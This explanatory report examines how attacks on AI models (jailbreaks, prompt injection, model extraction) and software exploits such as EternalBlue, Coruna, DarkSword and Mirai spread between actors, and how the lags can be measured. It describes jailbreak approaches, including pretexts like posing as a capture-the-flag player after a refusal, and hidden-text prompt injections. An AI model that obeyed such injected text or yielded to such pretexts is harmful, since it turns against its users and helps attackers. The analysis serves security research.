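# How attack techniques against AI models spread between actors, and how fast

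## What spreads, and how its speed is measured

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse certain requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have looked for ways around these safeguards. Some have also looked for ways to turn a model against the person using it, or to copy the model. The first person to find such a technique rarely stays its only user. Hobbyists post what they find, researchers publish it, criminals sell it, and hackers working for governments try it out. Security specialists have long tracked the same kind of spread in malware and in exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which provides a basis for comparison. Measuring how fast a technique spreads requires defining what spread, between whom, and from which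 date to which.

### Three families of technique

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a school's homework helper must not give finished answers, but a pupil gets them by asking it to play a teacher reading the answer sheet aloud. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they use. Some, like the pupil's, exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training never covered, such as a cipher or a language few people speak. Attackers can also automate the search with a program that tries strings of text until one works.

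How useful a jailbreak is to other people depends largely on how many kinds of requests and how many models it works on. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, and a transferable jailbreak works on models other than the one it first worked on. The people who use jailbreaks range from the curious to fraudsters and state-linked groups, meaning attackers whom investigators attribute, with stated confidence, to a government or its contractors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group and an Iranian group that each used false pretexts to get Gemini's help with hacking tools.

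In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the person using the model. The attacker hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them. For example, a baker might add a line of white text to a recipe page, asking any AI that summarises the page to end with a rhyme about bread. A visitor who asks an assistant for a summary then gets the rhyme too. This works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for instructions that the user types in.) The attacker doesn't need an account with the model, only control over something it will read. The damage is small if the model can only talk, but can be large if it can run code and use passwords. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals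 who used injections to extract API keys from other firms' AI systems. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A birdwatcher sends forty thousand descriptions of birds to a hosted identification model, saves the replies, and trains a small model of her own on them until it names birds almost as well. When the answers train another model, the copying goes by the name of distillation. Distillation is also an ordinary, legitimate method, which Google offers to its own cloud customers; the objection is to doing it without permission. (Older research, and NIST's definition with it, has a different target in view, namely the model's internal design and its numerical parameters.)

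Extraction appeals mostly to companies, because it saves them much of the time and computing power needed to build a strong model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) traces the attempts Google saw to private firms and researchers around the world. It records no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-linked groups that the team tracks. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns against Claude to seven AI labs based in China.

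### An idea, a text or tool, or access

An idea, a ready-made text or tool, or access to a model can spread from one actor to another. The recipient's skill matters most for an idea and least for access.

Someone who receives only an idea, such as "tell it you are taking part in a competition", still has to find wording that works on a particular model, notice when a plausible answer is useless, and start again when the developer changes something. But the idea outlasts any one wording, because people can use it to write a new prompt after a developer blocks the old one.

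A ready-made jailbreak text only has to be copied and pasted, but it tends to stop working quickly. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that from late 2024 users struggled to find working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots, and that those they did find usually lasted a few days or a week. A user who does not understand how the text works must then find another. The discussion turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because the developer cannot recall or repair the downloaded copies, an old jailbreak keeps working on them indefinitely, though these models are generally slower and of far lower quality.

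Tools take somewhat more work, since somebody has to install and configure them. Hughes and colleagues describe how this affected the older trade in hacking software. Buyers could not operate the tools, so a second market grew up to help them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service.

Access to a model is a service of that kind. A reseller passes customers' requests to a hosted model through accounts it controls, often fake or stolen ones, and may add a jailbreak that the customer never sees. The customer only has to pay and write prompts. Someone with a stolen API key is in much the same position, and Anthropic points out that the key's owner also pays for the computing and appears to be responsible for the activity. Access is the easiest of these things to take back, because the company can close the account or the owner can cancel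 the key, and the user won't have learned anything that can be used elsewhere.

Any count of how far a technique has spread therefore depends on whether it counts the people who use the technique or the people who understand it. If one person who understands a jailbreak builds it into a service with five thousand customers, many more people use it, though hardly any more understand how it works.

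### Dates and lags

To time a spread one would like to know when somebody discovered the technique, when it became public through publication or a leak, when the first malicious use took place, when another class of actor first used it, when use became widespread, and when a fix arrived. The classes of actor are hobbyists, researchers, criminals, companies and state-linked groups. Three intervals matter most:

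- The **first-use lag** runs from a technique's publication or leak to its first known malicious use.
- The **cross-group lag** runs from the first known use by one class of actor to the first known use by another.
- The **fix lag** runs from the day the defender learns of the technique to the day a fix is in place.

An invented case shows how they fit together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | A researcher discovers a wording that gets past a chatbot's refusals |
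| 10 March | She tells the developer in private |
| 24 March | She publishes the wording |
| 2 April | A fraudster uses it to write phishing e-mails, the first known malicious use |
| 14 April | The developer's fix goes live |
| 21 May | A state-linked group uses the wording on a second company's chatbot, which has the same weakness |
| 9 June | A reseller builds it into a service with thousands of customers |

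The first-use lag is 9 days, the cross-group lag 49 days and the fix lag 35 days. The wording was published two weeks into those 35 days, so it was public and still worked for three weeks. The fix protected only one company's users. The second company's fix lag is measured separately, from the day it learned of the wording, a date outsiders may never get. Mass use has no natural threshold, but the first sale of the attack as a service is a useful marker because it tends to leave a dated advertisement.

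Real data are rarely this complete. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, measures time from ChatGPT's release and looks for mentions of AI at each stage of a fraud. At two late stages, nobody had mentioned AI in the 58 months before the release, and the first mentions came 18 and 27 months after it. The study covers fraudsters' adoption of AI in general, not attacks on models, but the same method can be applied to attacks, with the same weaknesses. It dates discussion of AI, which may come before or after actual use. The results also depend on very few posts, since the two stages together contain 8 AI-related entries among more than 1,000.

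### Copied, bought or invented again

Suppose the fraudster in the invented case turns out, from old server logs, to have used the same wording on 20 March, four days before publication. The first-use lag becomes minus 4 days, and the cross-group lag grows to 62 days. The text may have leaked from the researcher or the developer, or the fraudster may have come up with it himself.

An actor can acquire a technique by copying someone who has shown it, by buying or stealing it, or by reinventing it independently. The lag between one actor having the technique and another having it measures the speed of transmission only if something passed between them. If both invented it independently, the lag indicates at most how hard the technique was to find. This also matters in practice, because a researcher who withholds a publication slows down copiers but not independent inventors.

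Identical wording is good evidence of copying. Computer Weekly reported that Google's analysts caught one state-linked group pasting publicly available prompts into Gemini and adding its own instructions at the end. Identical mistakes are stronger evidence. Two people may write the same short sentence independently, but they are unlikely to make the same misspelling in the same place or the same bug in the same function, while someone who copies the text or code reproduces these errors without noticing. Google Threat Intelligence Group used similar reasoning to infer that one author or a small group was probably behind HONESTCUE, malware that calls on Gemini to write part of its code. Many samples differed by small successive changes, and a single account had uploaded them to the virus-scanning site VirusTotal.

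Shared infrastructure, such as common servers or accounts, shows that actors are connected but not what passed between them. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi going through some of the fake accounts that Alibaba was using, which suggests that the three Chinese companies shared a supplier of access. It also found DeepSeek and Moonshot using the same replay method to get at Claude's hidden reasoning. That similarity is not enough to tell whether one took the method from the other, both got it from a third party, or each worked it out alone.

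Reinventing a technique leaves a record of failed attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the China-linked actor ask Gemini about weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and get a refusal. The actor then asked again, posing as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts hack practice targets. That worked, and the actor prefaced many later requests the same way. The Iranian group posed as a student with a final university project. A log that shows a refusal, then rewording, then success suggests that the actor found the trick by trial and error, though the actor may have read about it somewhere.

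Pretexts like these are easy to reinvent because people used them on each other long before chatbots existed. One forum user quoted by Hughes and colleagues describes jailbreaking as ordinary social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people, aimed at an AI. Anyone who has tricked a help desk into revealing a password already knows the method. A long string of seemingly random characters is much harder to reinvent, so two actors who have the same one very probably have a common source.

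### Where the evidence runs thin

Many of the dated cases come from the companies that run the models. Each company sees only its own platform, so it loses track of users who move to a rival's model. Anthropic describes one developer who built a platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Companies also choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

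In conventional hacking, security firms follow only some threats and report publicly on only some of those, favoring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims, according to *A tale of two cybers* (2020). Attacks on civil society groups, which cannot pay for expensive protection, are largely left out. The study attributes this to commercial incentives, since the reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence. Hughes and colleagues have the same complaint about AI, where vendors have reason to present small experiments as a major phenomenon and generally keep their data to themselves. In extraction cases, the reporting company also competes with the companies it accuses. The reported dates are still worth using, since a company's logs are probably the best record of when something happened on its platform, though a poor guide to how common it was.

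Forum data have nearly the opposite fault, in that they can miss a technique or record it late. Hughes and colleagues drew on 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the period to July 2026. Anyone can join these forums, so the threads reveal little about invite-only circles, larger criminal groups, or people who never post, and some of the trade may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Hughes and colleagues respond that a useful technique would eventually have produced a visible market on the forums. This is persuasive for things that people want to sell in quantity, but less so for a technique that loses its value once many people know it. They also report that developers of scripts and methods sell them at first and give them away once they have stopped working well. The date of a free post may therefore mark the end of a technique's useful life rather than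 the beginning.

The choice of threads can change the findings even within one set of forums. The same authors had a language model pick out relevant threads and found that these alone gave "a wholly misleading characterisation" compared with the random samples. A similar difference in selection probably explains why Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues disagree. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, while Hughes and colleagues found no major structural disruption of the hacking trade up to the middle of that year. Anthropic looked at the most striking cases on a single platform and Hughes and colleagues looked at everyday talk on open forums, so both may be right about what they studied.

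Investigators may notice a technique only after its true first use, so a measured first-use lag is an upper limit. A cross-group lag can be too long or too short, because investigators may notice either group's first use late. The error equals the delay in noticing the second group's use minus the delay in noticing the first's. If investigators notice the criminals' use ten days late and the state-linked group's use sixty days late, they will overestimate the lag by fifty days. A group that hides well will therefore appear to have adopted a technique later than it did.

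## Leaked exploits: EternalBlue and the iPhone kits Coruna and DarkSword

Software exploits were changing hands long before jailbreaks existed, and their spread is easier to date. Software makers date their patches, large outbreaks make the news, and the code often contains traces of who had it before. The most valuable exploits start out as zero-days, which use a flaw the software's maker has not yet fixed. Once the maker issues a fix, the exploit still works against every device whose owner hasn't installed it. This long period of usefulness after the fix explains much of what happened with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that leaked in 2017, and with Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone kits that spread from spies to thieves in 2025 and 2026.

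### EternalBlue

EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The attacker only needs a network connection to the target computer, so the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The exploit came from the collection of the Equation Group, security companies' name for the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to CBS News. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a large batch of the Equation Group's tools online on 14 April 2017, a date given by CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions.

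Some of the Equation Group's tools had already reached another country's hackers. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 by Buckeye, an espionage group linked to China. Buckeye installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor (a program that lets an attacker back into a computer). An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium in the same way. In both attacks, Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, rather than with EternalBlue. Bemstour combined two Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. Two other Equation Group exploits relied on one of these flaws, and Buckeye seems to have discovered the second flaw itself.

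Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. Buckeye's variant supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, possibly added by the original developers. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the program with which the Equation Group managed its tools, so it probably had only a few pieces of the collection. Symantec favors the explanation that Buckeye recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording. If so, using the tool against a competent opponent was enough to let that opponent copy it. Symantec found less support for two other explanations, a poorly secured Equation Group server and a disloyal insider.

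| Date | Event | Days from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye's first known use of DoublePulsar | −379 |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaws behind EternalBlue and its sister exploits | −31 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 0 |
| 24 April to 2 May 2017 | Adylkuzz, a program that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers, starts spreading through EternalBlue | 10 to 18 |
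| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry outbreak | 28 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya outbreak | 74 |

The Adylkuzz dates come from the security firm Proofpoint, which noticed the campaign only while investigating WannaCry. Excluding the NSA's own operations, the first-use lag was therefore at most 18 days for EternalBlue and minus 379 days for DoublePulsar. Measuring EternalBlue's lag to WannaCry, which is often treated as the first consequence of the leak, would overstate it by at least ten days. Adylkuzz ran quietly because a mining program earns more if nobody notices it, while WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

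The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military, although both looked like the work of extortionists. If they are right, both outbreaks show an exploit passing from one government's hackers to those of other governments. The cryptocurrency miners are better evidence that the exploit reached criminals. Measuring the lag from governments to criminals would require a starting date that only the NSA has.

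WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. A patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and large organisations often delay updates because they interrupt work and may break old software that the organisations depend on. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and made a patch for it freely available only after the WannaCry outbreak began.

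The way WannaCry and NotPetya spread made the delays more damaging. WannaCry was a worm, so each infected computer automatically searched for others to infect. NotPetya got into companies through a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread using EternalBlue and another leaked exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected because another computer on the same network was unpatched, and a company that had patched 95% of its computers could still lose most of them.

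Bemstour also remained in use after Buckeye dropped out of sight in mid-2017. Symantec saw it and the DoublePulsar variant used alongside different malware until at least September 2018. That month Symantec told Microsoft about the flaw that Buckeye had found on its own, and Microsoft fixed it about six months later, on 12 March 2019. Someone compiled a new version of Bemstour eleven days after the fix. Symantec couldn't tell whether this was Buckeye under another guise or an associated group that had acquired the tool.

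### Coruna

An iPhone has several layers of protection, so attackers usually need a chain of exploits, one to take control of the browser and others to break out of it and take over the phone. A kit packages such chains with a program that identifies a website visitor's phone and picks the exploits that fit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits in five full chains, covering iPhones running iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1, versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

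Google first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer (in July, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*), the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, in a hidden frame that delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group (UNC is Google's prefix for activity clusters it hasn't yet assigned to a known group). At the end of the year, Google found the kit again on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. UNC6691, a financially motivated actor operating from China, used these sites to attack iPhone visitors regardless of location.

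The criminals kept the exploits but changed the program installed at the end of the chain. Their program searched notes for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits were in native English. UNC6691 once put the developers' debug version online by mistake, with all the internal names readable, which showed Google that the kit was called Coruna. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 iPhones.

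Going by Google's sightings, Coruna took about five months to get from the vendor's customer to the suspected Russian spies, and about ten to reach the criminals. But Apple had fixed the browser flaw in Coruna's newest chain on 22 January 2024, thirteen months before Google saw anyone use the kit. Its developers had probably finished most of it by then, and copies could have changed hands at any time afterwards. The sightings show only the order in which the groups used the kit, not when each group got it, and even the order is uncertain because narrowly targeted attacks are easy to miss.

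The age of the exploits may help explain the order. A spy service that wants a particular official's phone needs an exploit for the version that official runs, which is often the latest. A thief can steal from any of the millions of people with old phones. An aging kit therefore loses most of its value for its first buyers while remaining valuable to criminals, so one would expect it to get cheaper and pass to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The Record reported that the security firm Lookout came to a similar view.

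The evidence on how Coruna changed hands is incomplete. Smalley ties the kit to Peter Williams, a former executive of Trenchant, the part of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. Williams pleaded guilty to stealing exploits and selling them for cryptocurrency, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. His thefts could plausibly explain how the kit left the contractor, but not how a surveillance company's customer came to use it, or whether the criminals got it from the Russian group, the same seller or someone else. In March 2026 Google still called the route unclear.

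Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. This overlap at most suggests that the same people wrote both sets of exploits, because other developers could have studied the two flaws after Kaspersky's discovery and written their own code. Shared code would be stronger evidence of common authorship.

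### DarkSword before the leak

DarkSword is a newer kit, for iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It uses six flaws, at least three of which were zero-days when attackers exploited them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it through several users over a few months:

| User | First seen | Targets in | iOS versions covered | Did the loader pick the right exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
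| UNC6748, a cluster with no known sponsor | Early November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | 18.4 at first, with 18.6 and then 18.7 added during the month | No, after each addition |
| PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor | Late November 2025 | Turkey, then Malaysia in January 2026 | 18.4 to 18.7 | Yes |
| UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | December 2025 | Ukraine | 18.4 to 18.6 | Yes |

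The last column covers the loader, a short script that checks the phone's iOS version and fetches a matching exploit. DarkSword had one browser exploit for versions before 18.6 and another for 18.6 onwards. UNC6748 began with only the older exploit. Several days later it added the newer one, but the new loader fetched the 18.6 exploit even when its check found an earlier version, so phones on earlier versions would have received the wrong exploit. The loader also didn't account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from this that somebody may have written the update months before UNC6748 obtained or used it. Later in November, UNC6748 added support for 18.7, but the new loader had a similar fault and sent the 18.7 exploit to every phone.

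The other two users, PARS Defense and UNC6353, had loaders that chose correctly. Google suggests that each may have repaired the script by hand, or that UNC6748 may have received its copy before DarkSword's developers corrected the mistake for later customers. The iOS versions each copy supported complicate both explanations. UNC6353 started last, yet its copy lacked the support for iOS 18.7 that the other two had. Its copy therefore probably branched off before the 18.7 update, and the group either held it for a while before using it or got it from someone who had. The copies also do not fit neatly into one series of releases. If the developers had already corrected the 18.6 loader, it is odd that UNC6748's later 18.7 version had the fault again, unless UNC6748 wrote that part itself.

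Other traces suggest that the users had a common supplier but got little help from it. All three used a small marker stored in the visitor's browser. UNC6748 set the marker and checked it to avoid attacking the same phone twice. UNC6353 set it but never checked it, and a Russian comment next to the line says, roughly, to just set the marker if it is still needed. Whoever wrote the comment evidently didn't know what the marker was for. UNC6353 also left full debugging messages in GHOSTBLADE, the program that collected victims' data, which Google thinks DarkSword's own developers wrote. PARS Defense, by contrast, encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone and disguised the loader. Such leftovers point to copying. They also show that the date a group first used DarkSword is a poor guide to when the group received it.

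Google had reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple fixed them in stages and finished with iOS 26.3 in February 2026, so the last fix took perhaps two or three months. When Google, Lookout and the phone-security firm iVerify made DarkSword public on 18 March, up to 270 million devices were still running versions that iVerify considered vulnerable (iVerify, 2026). iVerify had found the kit through a suspicious link on the same servers that the Russian group UNC6353 had used for Coruna. If UNC6353 had not reused those servers, DarkSword might have been discovered some months later.

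### DarkSword after the leak

Within days the kit was public. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that the code ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub by accident. The small-business site lil-business-blog dates this to 23 March 2026. It is a weak source for an important date, but the date fits the sequence of events. On 26 March a Russian group known as TA446 e-mailed links to the leaked kit, as The Hacker News (2026) reported from Proofpoint's research. One recipient was Leonid Volkov, a prominent Russian opposition politician. The first-use lag was thus about three days, and the e-mails came eight days after DarkSword's existence was publicly announced.

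Proofpoint had never seen TA446 go after Apple devices before. The leak gave the group an ability it had apparently lacked, and gave it almost at once. At that point, however, the kit had only moved between state-linked groups. Evidence of wider use accumulated over the following months:

- In a scan from April, the internet-mapping company Censys already had a set of 100 web addresses that it had matched by their files, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026).
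- On 31 July Censys described a Chinese-speaking actor, otherwise unidentified, who was running the leaked kit on a domain that also hosted fake sign-in pages for Amazon's cloud service, The Hacker News (2026) reported.
- By early August seven or eight independent groups were using the code, according to Antipov (2026), writing for SecurityLab.
- From 12 May to 17 November an operation called MoldyRoost bought online advertisements that led iPhone users in more than 47 countries to kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied over 480 advertising domains to it and found that its operators had not written the kits.

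The MoldyRoost operation used several kits, and when it began delivering DarkSword is uncertain. If it did so from the operation's first day, criminals were using DarkSword within 50 days of the leak and a little over six months after its first sighting in Saudi Arabia. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes a DarkSword variant that arrived in an Instagram advertisement while the user was scrolling, without the user having to tap on it. The variant was probably meant to steal cryptocurrency.

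State-linked groups kept using DarkSword after criminals took it up. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports a campaign that the French company Sekoia discovered in mid-October and linked to the Russian espionage group APT29. Between 27 August and 3 September, about five months after the leak, the attackers tampered with a Ukrainian web analytics service so that sites using it passed malicious code to their visitors. Phones running iOS 18.5 received the DarkSword chain. For iOS 16.7, which DarkSword had never covered, the attackers combined one of the flaws it exploits with an older flaw. To do this, they had to understand the kit well enough to take it apart and reuse a piece of it.

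By August, iVerify was tracking about 17,000 domains associated with second-generation variants of Coruna and DarkSword, according to ThreatCluster's *Coruna and DarkSword iOS Exploit Kits Targeting Users Globally* (2026). In some of these variants, criminals combined techniques from both kits, and iVerify informally called these "Darkuna", as Codekeeper noted. Together the kits cover most iOS versions from 13 to 18.7, so a criminal with both can attack far more old phones than a criminal with only one.

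The figure of 17,000 covers both kits and is a count of web addresses, not of groups or victims. Addresses are cheap to register, and Censys found that the operators it was following abandoned domains almost continually, while the control panels behind them stayed recognisable. One actor can also use a large number of addresses. ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026) covers research by the firm Ohey, which found that 3,821 gambling sites, all promoting one casino through one affiliate link, had been sending iPhones to the two kits since 10 November. Somebody had registered the domain behind the attack that morning, and the first casino site was using it less than six hours later. The 3,821 sites made up 57% of all the sites on which Ohey had seen the same page. A count of domains would suggest a sharp rise in users, though one person with a template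 may have set up all of these sites.

Infections are a better measure of harm, but the figures here come from people who chose to scan their phones. Smalley reported that iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers in 2026, and that it attributed about three quarters of its detections to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword and the rest to commercial spyware such as Pegasus. In December 2024 the firm had reported 2.5 Pegasus infections per 1,000 devices, but many of the people who had their phones checked then were prominent and had reason to suspect spyware. In 2026 four times as many ordinary consumers were using the free check, so the lower rate doesn't mean the danger had halved. The share of detections attributed to criminals is probably more reliable than the overall rate, though it also depends on who was scanned, and iVerify sells protection against the threat it is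 measuring.

A warning system designed around a tool's original users can miss attackers who obtain it later, and Apple's may have this problem. None of the owners of phones that iVerify found infected with either kit had received one of Apple's spyware warnings. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports iVerify's suggestion that Apple may be focusing too much on governments and well-known spyware companies.

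### How typical these cases are

EternalBlue, Coruna and DarkSword are famous because they spread widely, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how a typical exploit spreads. Larger studies give some idea of what is typical.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) looked for attacks that took place before a flaw was disclosed by searching Symantec's records from 11 million computers for the first appearance of files that antivirus software had linked to known flaws. It found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, after which their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times. Buckeye's case is close to this average, with 348 days between its first known attack and Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both it and the Equation Group exploited.

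That increase is the closest evidence of a general pattern like EternalBlue's, in which a few people quietly use an exploit for a year and then everyone has it. The method could find only attacks that left a recognisable file on a computer, and only flaws that eventually became known, so the average of 312 days leaves out the exploits that were best hidden.

For the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked when each flaw became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpiled flaws in a given year.

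*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated a much higher rate. Based on more than 4,300 reported flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, it found that two parties independently discover an estimated 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. Both figures can be right for the flaws they cover. Bug reports for popular browsers come from many people searching the same code with similar tools, sometimes for a reward, while a private group may deliberately look where others don't. Neither study could compare two secret stockpiles, so neither can show how often, say, American and Chinese hackers hold the same zero-day.

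The rates help distinguish copying from independent discovery. If a second group has a 5.7% chance of finding any one of DarkSword's six flaws in a year, and the finds are independent of one another, its chance of finding all six is about one in 30 million. At the 20% rate, it is about one in 16,000. The finds are surely not fully independent, since a team that is good at finding one iPhone flaw is more likely to find the next, but the assumption would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Although two groups that share one flaw may have found it separately, two that share the same six-flaw chain almost certainly got it from the same source, and we can conclude this without examining the code.

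A long chain is fragile because disclosing any one of its flaws can break it. If each flaw has a 5.7% chance of being disclosed within a year, the chance that somebody discloses at least one of the six in that time is about 30%. At 20% per flaw, it is about 74%. The owner of such a chain therefore has some reason to use or sell it soon.

In a series of analyses of flaws known to have been exploited, the Google-owned security firm Mandiant measured how long after a patch attackers first exploited each flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. Of the 138 flaws in the 2023 analysis, attackers had used 97 as zero-days. They exploited 12% of the other 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

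By the standard of 2018, EternalBlue's timing was fairly ordinary. Criminals are first known to have used it between 41 and 49 days after the patch, and it stood out for the scale of the attacks. The later figures suggest that attackers have become much quicker at turning a patch into an attack, partly because a skilled reader can see from the patch what was wrong. After DarkSword leaked, attackers did not even have to work from the patch. Mandiant's averages cover only flaws that are known to have been exploited. The great majority are not, so the averages do not show that a typical flaw comes under attack within five days. They also measure only the time to the first known attack, when a single group may still be the only one with the exploit.

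## Leaked malware code: Zeus, Mirai, Babuk and LockBit

An exploit such as EternalBlue loses its value as people install the patch. Malware source code, the human-readable text from which a programmer builds a malicious program, can stay useful for much longer. Malware authors usually distribute only the finished program and keep the source private. Anyone who obtains the source can change the program's targets, rewrite the parts that antivirus software recognises, or add a new way of breaking into computers when a patch closes the old one. Each new version tends to keep some of the original function names, comments and mistakes, so researchers can often work out which program descends from which.

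Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, is an early example. Its source code leaked in 2011. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) counts about 62,000 lines in it and estimates that a program of that size takes some 18 months to develop. The paper also compares Zeus with KINS, a related banking program that it dates to 2011, and finds 37 shared passages averaging 57 lines, or about 2,100 of KINS's 89,000 lines. Much of the rest may be new work, though such comparisons miss passages that a programmer has rewritten.

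### Mirai

Mirai takes over routers, security cameras and video recorders and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The operator can make them all flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai's creators ran a company that sold DDoS protection to Minecraft game servers, and they used the botnet to create demand for it. On 30 September 2016 one of them, under the name Anna-senpai, published the source code on a hacking forum.

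*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured what happened next unusually well because of a shortcut in Mirai's code. An infected device looks for victims by sending connection requests to random internet addresses. Each request carries a sequence number that is normally random, but Mirai set it to the address it was contacting. The researchers monitored 4.7 million addresses from 18 July 2016 to 28 February 2017. They expected about 86 requests to match this pattern by chance and recorded 116.2 billion, from 55.4 million addresses. The number of addresses greatly overstates the number of devices, because internet providers keep giving the same device new ones. The researchers therefore counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, which peaked at about 600,000.

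To see who was running the botnets, the team collected 1,028 different Mirai programs from VirusTotal and from honeypots, decoy devices set up to be infected. The programs contained the names of the servers that controlled infected devices. The team used records of internet name lookups to group the servers that shared infrastructure.

By September 2016, before the release, Mirai already had 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its creators had been improving it, and VirusTotal had received 24 different versions. In mid-October, about two weeks after the release, newer groups of servers overtook the original botnet in lookups at a large US internet provider. One of these groups attacked the internet company Dyn on 21 October, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The first-use lag was therefore at most 21 days and probably closer to 14. By the end of February, Antonakakis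 and colleagues had found 33 groups of servers with no infrastructure in common. There were probably fewer than 33 operators, since some of the groups attacked the same targets (Bursztein, *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*).

The number of infected devices did not grow along with the number of operators. The hourly counts don't match Pindrop's October report that the botnet had more than doubled since the release, to nearly half a million devices. The total jumped to 600,000 only after 26 November, 57 days after the release, when a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of these routers, patched them soon afterwards, and by late February the total had fallen to about 100,000. The operators were also competing for the same badly secured devices. Mirai shuts down rival malware on a device it infects, including other versions of Mirai,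 and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that the team observed.

Mirai logs in to devices with a list of 62 default usernames and passwords. Many operators changed this list, and the team found 48 new lists between November and February. Such changes were neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The group that attacked Dyn had the most lookups, although its programs showed no development. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked 19th out of 33.

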